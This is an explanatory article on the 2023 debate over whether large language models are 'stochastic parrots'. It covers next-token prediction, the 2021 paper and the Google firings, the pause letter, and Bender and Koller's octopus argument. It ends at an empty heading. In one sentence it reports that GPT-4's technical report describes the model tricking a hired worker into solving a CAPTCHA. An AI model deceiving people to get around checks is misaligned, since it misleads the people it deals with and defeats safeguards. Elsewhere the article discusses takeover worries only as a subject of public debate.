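# The 2023 dispute over whether large language models are mere stochastic parrots

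## Language models, the 2021 paper and the two camps

In 2023 researchers, executives and journalists argued in public about what large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do. Some critics called them "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper, to mean that the programs recombine text without understanding it and that companies were overselling them. Others saw signs of understanding in the newest models and were frightened by how fast the models' abilities were growing. The dispute was as much about risk as about language. Many of the critics studied harms that AI was already causing, while many of those who were frightened expected far worse from later systems. Each side came to doubt the other's good faith.

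### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Researchers call the pieces tokens; a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose the text so far reads "She poured the coffee into a". The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which runs to tens of thousands. To keep the arithmetic small, pretend there are only three, with these invented probabilities: "cup" 0.70, "mug" 0.25, "bucket" 0.05. The computer now draws a random number between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.70 gives "cup", anything from 0.70 up to 0.95 gives "mug", and the rest gives "bucket". Say the draw is 0.81. The program writes "mug", adds it to the text, and starts again with "She poured the coffee into a mug" to find the token after that. A chatbot's essay comes out of a thousand or so rounds of this. (The draw is the "stochastic" part, the word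 meaning "governed by chance". Run the same sentence again and the coffee may well go into a cup.)

The probabilities come from training. The model is a neural network, in effect an enormous formula with adjustable numbers, or parameters. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. They start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training software feeds the network a stretch of real text and checks how much probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the real sentence went on with "mug", the penalty in the example is −ln 0.25, about 1.39; if it went on with "cup", −ln 0.70, about 0.36. The software then nudges the parameters in whatever direction would have made the penalty slightly smaller, and moves on. Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*,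 describes this as a game that GPT-3 played trillions of times, on a large fraction of the text on the open internet. (Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, gave the lecture in November 2022 while on leave at OpenAI.)

Nobody writes grammar or facts into the network. It learned whatever grammar and facts it has because learning them made the penalty smaller. People later argued over how much that learning amounts to.

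After this first stage, a network continues text but may not answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may produce more quiz questions, because such lines often appear in lists on the web. Companies therefore add a second stage, fine-tuning on human preferences. People write examples of good answers, and the model trains on them. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers with a high predicted ranking. OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 models trained this way, in early 2022, and ChatGPT used the same method.

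The finished chatbot still draws one token at a time in the same way, but its probabilities now favour what human raters liked as well as what is likely to appear on the internet. "It just predicts the next word" therefore fairly describes how a chatbot runs but only partly explains where its predictions come from.

### *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*

The phrase comes from a paper published before that second stage was common. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) took a language model to be any system whose training consists of predicting strings of text. Their concern was size, and the paper's subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" BERT, a Google model that many researchers were using by 2019, had 340 million parameters. By early 2021, another Google model, Switch-C, had 1.57 trillion, more than four thousand times as many.

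Emily M. Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Angelina McMillan-Major was a doctoral student there. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together. Google had told its employees to take their names off the paper, and Mitchell appears on it as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a magazine profile of Bender, Mitchell chose the pseudonym to mark the "group of authors who got erased". The acknowledgements give the number of authors as seven, of whom four remain on the title page. The paper surveys other people's findings to argue against building ever larger models by default, and it includes no original experiments.

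That case begins with energy and money. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The figure isn't typical, because the procedure included an automated search through many network designs, which most projects never run. By the same estimates, an ordinary training run for BERT used about as much energy as a flight across the United States. Their point about fairness is stronger. They ask whether people in the Maldives, or in flooded parts of Sudan, should suffer the climate effects of English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The price of computing also limits who can take part in the research. By one estimate, raising the standard quality score in machine translation by 0.1 cost $150,000 in computing.

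Bender and colleagues also argue that the vast size of web text does not make it representative. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links that users had posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Cleaning the data can make the skew worse. One large collection drops every page that contains any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex. The filter removes pornography, but they infer from the word list that it also removes a good deal of writing by and for gay and transgender people. They use the term "documentation debt" for a collection that nobody documented while building it and that has since grown too large to document. They recommend gathering only as much text as the budget allows developers to document.

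Models trained on such text pick up its prejudices. Researchers had already found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and that GPT-3 could produce abusive sentences from harmless prompts. In a system that sorts job applications, for example, such a bias would be hard for both the people running it and the applicants to see. Bender and colleagues also worry that trying to beat language tests with ever larger models takes effort away from building systems that might really capture meaning, and from assembling smaller collections of text that somebody has read.

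The last group of risks comes from fluency. People are quick to read an intention into any well-formed sentence, so fluent text can mislead even when nobody means it to. Extremists could also use it to fill a recruitment forum with invented sympathisers. In the paper's most concrete case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the example is imperfect, because a translation starts from something a person meant, but the harm still came from readers trusting a machine's sentence.

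*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* defines a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how those forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". The reasoning, which Bender had worked out earlier with the linguist Alexander Koller, is that a system that learns only from text has no access to what the text is about. Bender summarized this as "There's no there there" in UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021).

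By the time the paper appeared in March 2021, two of its authors had lost their jobs at Google in the dispute over it. Simonite (2021) reconstructs the first departure in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. In late November 2020, a Google executive ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru offered to remove her own name if the company disclosed who had reviewed the work and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she would leave after a transition. Google rejected the offer and ended her employment at once, also citing an angry email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Mitchell then ran a script through her work email to collect evidence of discrimination. Google fired her on 19 February 2021 and cited the removal of confidential documents in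 a statement to Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021).

Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, made the company's case against the paper itself in an email, printed in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the paper had reached reviewers one day before its deadline instead of two weeks, and that it ignored newer work on saving energy and reducing bias. The second complaint seems to be a matter of degree. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft, which had 128 references, mentioned efforts to shrink models and measure their bias but argued that they fell short. Thousands of people inside and outside Google signed a letter of protest. Simonite reports that many of the AI researchers who read the draft as it circulated thought it neither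 controversial nor especially remarkable.

The phrase became better known than the survey, and its meaning changed as it spread. By November 2022 Aaronson was describing sceptics for whom "stochastic parrots" meant systems that "regurgitate their training data". A program that wrote new sentences without understanding them would be a parrot in the paper's sense but not in this looser one. In much of the later argument, people refute the claim that models are parrots in one sense and believe they have also refuted it in the other.

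### Two camps at the end of 2022

Gebru, Bender and many of their allies belonged to what people loosely called "AI ethics". The other group was called "AI safety" or "AI alignment". "Ethics camp" and "safety camp" are shorthand for the two groups, with a caveat explained below.

The ethics camp had grown out of research on biased algorithms, with some influence from critical theory and the sociology of science. Its members feared harms that were already happening or clearly imminent, including discrimination by automated systems, mistreatment of workers, environmental damage, and the concentration of power in a few unaccountable companies. Gebru had written years before that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community". Members of the camp worked in universities and, in large numbers, at the technology companies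 they criticised, because the companies had the money. After December 2020 that arrangement looked unstable. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

The safety camp feared that a system more capable than people might pursue a goal nobody had quite intended. In the standard example, a system put in charge of a paperclip factory starts turning the solar system into paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of this worry, had been writing about it for about twenty years. Much of the camp's support came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. One of the movement's main funders, the cryptocurrency magnate Sam Bankman-Fried, lost his fortune in November 2022.

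The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that the safety camp had alignment teams in universities and at some AI laboratories, though fewer laboratories had alignment teams than ethics teams; Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (2022) reprints the passage. The safety camp also had odd ties to industry. OpenAI began as a project to keep AI from destroying the world, yet according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, its co-founder Sam Altman predicted that AI would probably end the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime.

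At the end of 2022, several people in the safety camp did not credit language models with understanding. In Vox's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, first published in August 2022, Piper explained that current systems posed limited danger partly because they lacked a good model of the world. Aaronson told his audience that GPT-3 could not form any intention beyond predicting the next token. People in the two camps could therefore describe current systems in similar terms. They disagreed about what would come next, and about whether it made sense to worry about that while present harms were neglected.

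The two camps also disliked each other. Aaronson, who was new to the subject, had thought "ethics" and "alignment" meant nearly the same thing, and was surprised to find two communities that "despise each other". He attributed this partly to politics, since the ethics side was almost entirely on the left and the alignment side was often centrist or libertarian. Häggström (2024) thinks the remark is too pointed, but truer than one would wish.

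In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe the stereotype of each camp and dispute it. They consider the labels "ethics" and "safety" misleading, because concern for future generations is itself an ethical position, and a person singled out by a biased police system has a safety problem. Both camps doubt that AI companies will act responsibly, and they support many of the same rules. Bristow and colleagues do find real differences, mainly over how likely AI is to escape control. The camps also differ in values, since one gives priority to people who are already badly off and the other to the greatest number of people, including future people. But many researchers fit neither description. Aaronson wanted a single field to cover the whole range of worries, and called his own position "reform" alignment, as opposed to an "orthodox" wing. The parrots paper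 thanks Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, among others, for commenting on drafts, and both had worked on policy at OpenAI.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Weil recounts that about a million people signed up in the first five days, and a question that had mostly occupied specialists suddenly had a very large audience. On 4 December Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on Twitter: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". He was joking that the phrase is no insult to language models because it describes people too. If people also only produce likely continuations of what they have heard, the phrase doesn't distinguish them from the machine. Bender thought this comparison underrated people.

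## How GPT-4 and the pause letter turned the question into a public quarrel

Bender's answer to Altman's joke reached a general readership on 1 March 2023, when *New York* magazine published its profile of her online. She told Weil that people "want to believe so badly that these language models are actually intelligent". Microsoft's Bing chatbot was in the news because Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* had published an exchange in which it produced lines about hacking into any system on the internet. Bender saw two ways to respond. Readers could take the lines at face value and conclude that a malicious agent had written them, which she called the Terminator fantasy. Or they could notice how strongly the product encourages people to imagine an agent, and ask why a company would design it that way. Much of what she said publicly over the following weeks fits the second response.

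Weil also describes a panel from July 2022 on which Bender debated Christopher Manning, a Stanford computational linguist who thinks the contexts in which a word appears can give its meaning. They disagreed politely about how children learn language and what matters in communication. In Weil's account, though, their deepest disagreement was over why people were building these machines and whom the machines would serve, which had little to do with linguistics. In March 2023 the wider argument also turned to those questions and became less polite.

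### GPT-4, the anniversary and *Sparks*

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. In its technical report, the company reported human-level results on various professional and academic tests. It did not disclose the model's size, the computing power used to train it or how it assembled the training data, as VentureBeat (2023) pointed out. A long section on safety describes how GPT-4 could trick a hired worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Bender mocked the report's safety testing. Within days of the release, Altman told ABC News that OpenAI was "a little bit scared" of the technology.

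That Friday, 17 March, Gebru, Mitchell and Bender marked the second anniversary of the parrots paper with an online event, "Stochastic Parrots Day", hosted by Gebru's institute, DAIR. About 3,300 people attended, according to DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day*. One attendee compiled the many readings recommended in the chat into DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day Reading List* (2023).

Bender complained there that companies were putting all their effort into ever larger models, ignoring the risks the 2021 paper had laid out and "saying, but see, we're building something that really understands". She also noted that OpenAI had given safety as its reason for not revealing the training data. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had recommended documenting data to protect against harm, so safety was now an argument both for documenting training data and for withholding it.

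Gebru admitted that she had not foreseen how many people would have to read "horrible toxic text" so that companies could keep it out of their products, and that the paper had missed this. (Weil reports that OpenAI contracted out such work, some of it to people in Kenya who earned about $2 an hour.) Mitchell recalled that they had hurried because language models were about to take off and there was still no paper on their harms to cite. "We have to do this right now or that citation won't be there", she remembered thinking, or else the discussion would ignore the obvious problems. Less than two weeks after the event, the pause letter, the most widely read document of the dispute, cited the paper, but Mitchell still thought the discussion had gone in the wrong direction.

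Before that, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) reported early experiments with GPT-4 on problems from mathematics, programming and other fields. The fourteen researchers thought they could see the beginnings of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that can compete with people at almost any task. They worked at Microsoft, which was backing OpenAI financially. The other side would rely on the paper, which Bender described as speculative fiction.

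### The pause letter and its footnotes

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works on extreme risks from new technology. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. In March its staff drafted an open letter with advice from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and from the heads of several other organisations.

The letter is dated 22 March, but the institute was still holding it under embargo when somebody shared it on social media. By the night of 28 March it was public and had over 1,100 signatures, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions false signatures in the names of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute tightened its checks, and by 5 May it counted 27,565 signatures. Most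 headlines mentioned Elon Musk's.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments were to impose the pause if companies did not stop voluntarily. Other research could continue, and GPT-4 could stay on the market.

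The signatories give their reasons as four questions: whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Propaganda was already a practical worry with the chatbots of 2023, while the worry about losing control concerned their successors.

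The letter's footnotes caused the trouble. The letter opens by saying that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity", as extensive research has shown. The first footnote cites twelve works as that research. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* comes first, though only because the list is alphabetical. The list also includes books about machines that outthink people, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Tegmark's own *Life 3.0*. The second footnote cites Altman's "a little bit scared" interview and one with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, for the claim that leading laboratories acknowledge the risks. The third cites the *Sparks* paper and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 for the statement that "Contemporary AI systems are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

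Together, these sentences make the argument that systems that can compete with human intelligence are dangerous, that today's systems are starting to compete with it, and that the laboratories should therefore stop. The letter's writers cited the parrots paper in their first footnote to support the first claim. But Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors rejected the second claim, and part of their warning depends on rejecting it, because they feared that readers would credit a fluent program with an understanding it doesn't have. In their view, anyone who accepts the second claim, which the letter supports in its third footnote, has already made that mistake.

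The two footnotes only partly contradict each other. The energy used in training and the prejudices in web text are problems whether or not a model understands anything, and a person could worry about both and still believe everything in *Sparks*. The letter's writers could fairly have cited *Stochastic Parrots* for the claim that large language models pose serious risks to society, but they cited it for a claim about "human-competitive intelligence", which its authors did not think language models had.

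### What the parrots authors objected to

Bender replied on Twitter as soon as the letter was out. She agreed that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race, but wrote that "no one has developed a 'digital mind'" and that nobody was developing one. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* quotes her as saying that the 2021 paper was about power concentrating in the hands of people, systems reproducing oppression, and damage to both the "information ecosystem" and the natural one, not about AI being too powerful. She also called some of the letter's claims "unhinged", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

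Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters on 31 March that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Her larger complaint was about the letter's priorities, and she said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". By taking "a lot of questionable ideas as a given", she said, the letter promoted a story about AI that suited the institute's supporters.

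The four listed authors replied jointly on the same day in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. It opens with their summary that the harms of "so-called AI" are present and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Most of the statement discusses the implications of attributing these harms to people and companies.

The authors objected first to the letter's vocabulary. In a passage reproduced by Axbom (2023), they argue that inflated, humanising language makes people think there is a sentient being behind the text. Such people then trust ChatGPT's output too readily and may blame the program when something goes wrong, although "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". On this view, a phrase like "powerful digital minds" does some harm even when the writer means it as a warning.

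They also attacked longtermism, the philosophy they saw behind the letter, which holds that protecting the enormous number of people who might live in the future is a leading moral priority. The statement describes the institute as a longtermist organisation, in sympathy with a future of enhanced "posthumans", space colonies and trillions of digital people. Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, quotes them calling longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the actual harms of AI systems in use. They named three such harms: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few, synthetic media were spreading everywhere, and power was concentrating in very few hands, which made inequality worse.

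This led them to a more radical position than the letter's request for a six-month delay. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and the design of their models, label synthetic media so that people always recognise it, and take responsibility for their products' output. They disliked the letter's talk of giving society time to adapt, because it treated the technology's course as settled. The race towards larger models, they wrote, was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run"; companies had chosen it for profit, and regulation could change it.

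Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them acknowledging that they agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations and had proposed some of them in 2021. Their example was "provenance and watermarking systems", which help people tell real media from synthetic. They thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed these recommendations. The letter and the statement probably overlapped further, since the letter also calls for independent audits, new regulators and legal liability for harm that AI causes, and the statement calls for companies to be accountable.

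The charge that the letter ignored present harms was only partly fair. The signatories mention propaganda, jobs and threats to democracy, but they ask for nothing on behalf of the people who label data and do not demand that companies reveal what they train on. The treatment of data workers and the disclosure of training data were the two things the parrots authors most wanted the law to deal with. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a critic of longtermism, made the point about data workers to Popular Science, citing poorly paid Kenyan contractors.

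Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher in the first footnote, objected for different reasons. She had co-written a paper arguing that AI could already make existential threats worse, for instance by influencing decisions about climate change or nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. She also thought it "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a letter that warned of untruth when misinformation on Twitter had reportedly risen since he bought it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work appears in the same footnote, stood by the letter.

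### How the letter's side replied

Tegmark defended the footnote by telling Reuters that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the letter. But that sentence used the phrase "human-competitive intelligence", which the Stochastic Parrots authors had specifically objected to.

The Future of Life Institute answered the other points better in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), published on 31 March. It replied to the accusation of hype that many leading scientists think AGI is achievable, that several companies have made it their stated goal, and that no known law of nature forbids it. "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this", the staff wrote, but if they were right the consequences would be profound. This is an argument from uncertainty, and pointing to GPT-4's limits does not answer it. The opening of the letter had sounded much more certain.

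The institute listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, and damage to workers and the environment as present harms, which is close to the "Stochastic Parrots" authors' own list. It said it had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against these harms, and that the two kinds of problem were "not mutually exclusive".

It also answered Mitchell's question about what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Most researchers, it said, accept the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This could work in principle, but OpenAI had not published how much computation went into GPT-4, so outsiders could not have set the threshold at GPT-4's level or checked who was over it. A verifiable pause would have needed some of the disclosure that Bender, Gebru and their co-authors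 were demanding.

Musk had helped found OpenAI and left it in 2018. His foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, which made it the largest donor the institute listed. Tegmark called it "quite hilarious" to suppose that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor, and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

Some signatories shared much of Bender and her co-authors' scepticism about language models. The clearest case is Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the models. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he wrote that he still thought them unreliable and nowhere near AGI, but believed they could "rip apart our social fabric" because companies were releasing them so widely and carelessly. He added that many who signed were at least as worried about the short term as about the long term. The letter's text was final before he saw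 it. He had his own proposal, modelled on the way regulators test medicines, but he explains in *I am not afraid of robots* that he decided a coalition with people he often disagreed with was worth more than publicly criticising their proposal. Bender and her co-authors chose to criticise the letter publicly.

In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that he signed the pause letter because progress had accelerated unexpectedly, and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier. A machine passes the Turing test if a person exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell that it is not human. Bengio thought systems like GPT-4 now passed, and could trick people into believing they were talking with a peer. Bender had been making a very similar point about machines that make people imagine a mind. She wanted companies to stop building and describing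 these machines as if they had minds, whereas Bengio wanted everyone to slow down until societies had worked out how to protect themselves.

### From the letter to the dictionary people

Bender kept up her criticism on 3 April in Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023), calling talk of AI taking over the world "a large distraction and a sales technique". She argued that if a product might turn into a world-ending monster, the company behind it would seem to have made something very special. That may describe the effect of such talk, but it doesn't explain well why people signed the pause letter. Marcus was hardly advertising language models, and the signatories were asking companies to stop making stronger ones.

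The sales theory fit the next public warning better. On 30 May several hundred researchers and executives signed a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) names Altman and Hassabis among them, and both did have products to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at Toronto whose work underlies modern neural networks, also signed, and the theory fits him badly. The statement has no footnotes and makes no claim about what existing systems can do.

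No laboratory paused in response to the March letter. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, which he said were locked in a "race to the bottom".

In April, Marketplace was already calling "stochastic parrot" a catchphrase for both sceptics of generative AI and their critics. Bender's list of press coverage, the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots*, includes a November *New Yorker* piece by the illustrator Angie Wang, "Is My Toddler a Stochastic Parrot?" Wang answered that a toddler learns language to describe a life, which a language model does not have.

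In January 2024 the American Dialect Society voted on its words of 2023. Ben Zimmer, who chaired the society's new words committee, told the language museum Planet Word that AI had produced so many candidates that the society gave it a category of its own for the year. "Stochastic parrot" won that category, trailing "ChatGPT" by 106 votes to 111 in the first round but winning the runoff by 147 to 130 (American Dialect Society, 2024). It also came fourth of nine nominees for the overall word of the year, which went to "enshittification", a word for the way online platforms decay.

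The vote is a poor guide to public opinion. A few hundred people took part, at an event held alongside the annual meeting of American linguists, of whom Bender is one. The society says its members vote in fun, and the same ballot offered "effective altruism" and "artificial intelligence" as candidates for euphemism of the year. The definition that voters saw is a better guide to what the phrase had come to mean: "large language model that can generate plausible synthetic text without having any understanding". Most of the 2021 paper was about energy use, biased data and the power of a few companies, but the definition mentions none of these.

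## The case that language models handle form without meaning

The definition on the linguists' ballot rests on an argument older than the phrase. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the controversy, traces it to a blog post and a long Twitter dispute in 2018 about whether a system can learn the meaning of a language from its form alone. Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, set out their side in *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020), which won a prize at that year's main conference in their field. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They concluded that, in principle, no amount of text alone can teach a system meaning.

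### The argument in steps

Bender and Koller argue in ordinary prose, but their case divides fairly easily into steps:

1. Form is whatever anyone can observe of language, such as ink on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a signer's hands.
2. Meaning is a relation between forms and something other than form. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to get across.
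3. To understand an expression is to work back from e to i.
4. Communicative intents are about things outside language. The thing may be a window somebody wants open, a bank balance or a world that exists only in the speaker's head.
5. A language model trains on expressions alone. It gets the e of each pair and never the i.
6. The expressions by themselves do not reveal which intents go with them.
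7. So a language model cannot learn M, and by step 3 it does not understand.

A speaker's intent often goes beyond the conventional meaning of the words. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may want the window shut. The listener guesses this from the conventional meaning and what she knows about the room and the speaker. Bender and Koller think a language model lacks the conventional meanings too, because those also connect English to things outside the language.

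Steps 1 to 4 are more or less definitions, and step 5 was a fair description of most language models in 2020. The argument depends mostly on step 6. Suppose a harbour once signalled to ships with a red lamp and a green one, the keeper logged each signal as "dax" or "wug", and only the log survives. A historian could work out that "wug" follows "dax" 70% of the time and forge a convincing extra page, but would have no idea which word meant the red lamp, even with another thousand pages of the log.

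English is much harder to judge than the log. Its words constrain one another in many ways (coconuts grow on trees, and people crack them open and drink what is inside), so few ways of matching words to things would fit all of it. A clever enough learner might work out much of the matching from those constraints alone. Bender and Koller's definitions do not rule that out, and the two used thought experiments to make step 6 convincing.

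### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. O, a hyperintelligent octopus, taps the cable. O has never seen either island and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting patterns. It notices that certain words turn up in similar places, and in time it can predict B's replies with great accuracy. But if O were shown a coconut among other objects, it could not tell which one the word "coconut" refers to.

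O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. At first this works, because A and B mostly exchange small talk, which only has to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed instructions and asks how his turns out. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and cannot build a catapult. But B used to answer similar messages with praise, so O replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied. If she is, Bender and Koller say, she alone has given the reply its meaning.

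Finally an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks for help in making a weapon. O has no idea what she is talking about, and here the deception would come out, if the bear did not eat A first. (Weil's retelling merges the last two episodes and makes the catapult the advice that O should have given about the bear. In the paper, the catapult shows that a reply can satisfy a reader when there is no understanding behind it.)

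Making the octopus hyperintelligent was a good choice because it rules out a lack of intelligence as the cause of O's trouble. The story contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that O never understood anything, even while the small talk was going well. The second is a prediction that O's ignorance will eventually show in its behaviour. Bender and Koller tested this prediction informally by giving GPT-2 a message like A's, and they printed its useless continuations in an appendix.

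### Java without a computer

A second thought experiment depends less on psychology than the one with the bear. A language model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The training data contains only the code, with no compiler and no output from running the programs. The model must then give the output of a new program.

Bender and Koller openly call it ridiculous to ask a language model to run Java programs when it has never seen one run. The test is deliberately unfair, to show that the training data leaves out meaning. In Java, a program's meaning is defined exactly, as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and the model never sees that function. They describe a similar test in which a model is trained on English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. If asked how many dogs in a picture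 are jumping, the model would have no way of knowing which part of the picture "dog" refers to.

The Java example is clearer, but it also revealed the first weakness in the argument. People pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair an input with the output it should give, so a model trained on enough of them has had access to some of Java's meaning. They agreed that this could be enough to learn from, but replied that somebody would first have to build the learner to recognise and interpret the tests. That reply looks weak now, because current models can often predict what a short program will print without running it, even though nobody built a unit-test reader into them. Their training text also includes tutorials and beginners' questions with the output pasted in, so they do not meet the conditions of the thought experiment. Hardly any real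 collection of text would, which limits how much the thought experiment can show about real models.

Bender and Koller also draw on how children learn language. In slides for a medical audience in November 2023, Bender explained that interaction is key to how babies learn a language, and that hearing it on television or radio alone is not enough. This is good evidence about babies, but weaker evidence about a program that reads vastly more text than any child hears and may learn quite differently.

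### What the 2021 passage claims

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues in less than a page that language models handle form without meaning. Just before its famous definition of a stochastic parrot, it says that a model's text is not grounded in an intent to communicate, in any model of the world or in any model of the reader's state of mind. It adds that readers supply the missing meaning. An experiment could count against one of these four claims without bearing on the others.

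Communicative intent is the hardest to test. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues say that steering a model towards a chosen style or topic is not the same as intent. To tell the two apart, they suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A court might be able to answer that, but no experiment on a neural network could. Taken literally, the test would also mean that a new liability law could give a chatbot communicative intent, which can't be quite what they meant. On a more ordinary view, having an intent means having some plan for what one's words should achieve, and researchers can look for plans inside a network.

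The claim about the world is the most open to experiment. If a model has an internal representation of how part of the world is arranged, and its text changes when researchers alter that representation, then the paper's denial of "any model of the world" is false as most people would read it. Salvaggio (2026), who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge and is sympathetic to the paper, reads the phrase more narrowly. He allows that a language model may have a model of a closed world made of the patterns in how people write. He notes that a chatbot with a live railway timetable can report whether a train has left, but it receives the train's position as more text. Almost no experiment on the network would refute his reading, because it concerns where the model's information comes from.

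The claim Salvaggio finds hardest to accept is that language models have no model of the reader. He points out that the industry puts great effort into fitting text to an imagined reader, largely by training models on human feedback. Experimenters can test this claim without examining a model's internals, by checking whether the model adjusts its explanations to what a reader knows or wrongly believes.

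"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) bases all three denials on the claim that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Salvaggio acknowledges that the internet is full of people sharing thoughts with listeners, but he answers that the data preserves the surface of this sharing and leaves out the intent behind it. As he puts it, "A dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic." His answer is a fair statement of step 5, but it assumes step 6, that nobody could recover the intent from the surface.

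Evidence that people read understanding into a program's text dates back to ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It ran on a few simple rules, two of which Bender (2026) describes in *Artificial Intelligence*. One turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Another answered any sentence containing "everybody" with "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist, a role that required almost no knowledge because the program could turn people's statements into questions. He expected that anyone who saw the rules would stop imagining that it understood. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

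ELIZA shows that people find a mind in text that has none behind it, so feeling understood is poor evidence of understanding. ELIZA doesn't show that there is never anything behind the text. The 2021 passage claims only that the reader's comprehension is an illusion if one side of the exchange has no meaning to convey. The other arguments have to show that this condition holds for language models.

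The word "haphazardly" in the definition is hard to defend on any reading, because a model's choices follow probabilities that training has fitted very closely to real text. The LessWrong essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* says the 2021 paper made a reasonable case that the models of its day lacked genuine understanding, but calls the definition philosophically imprecise and criticizes people for still using it after researchers have refuted specific claims in it.

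### Whether meaning needs anything outside language

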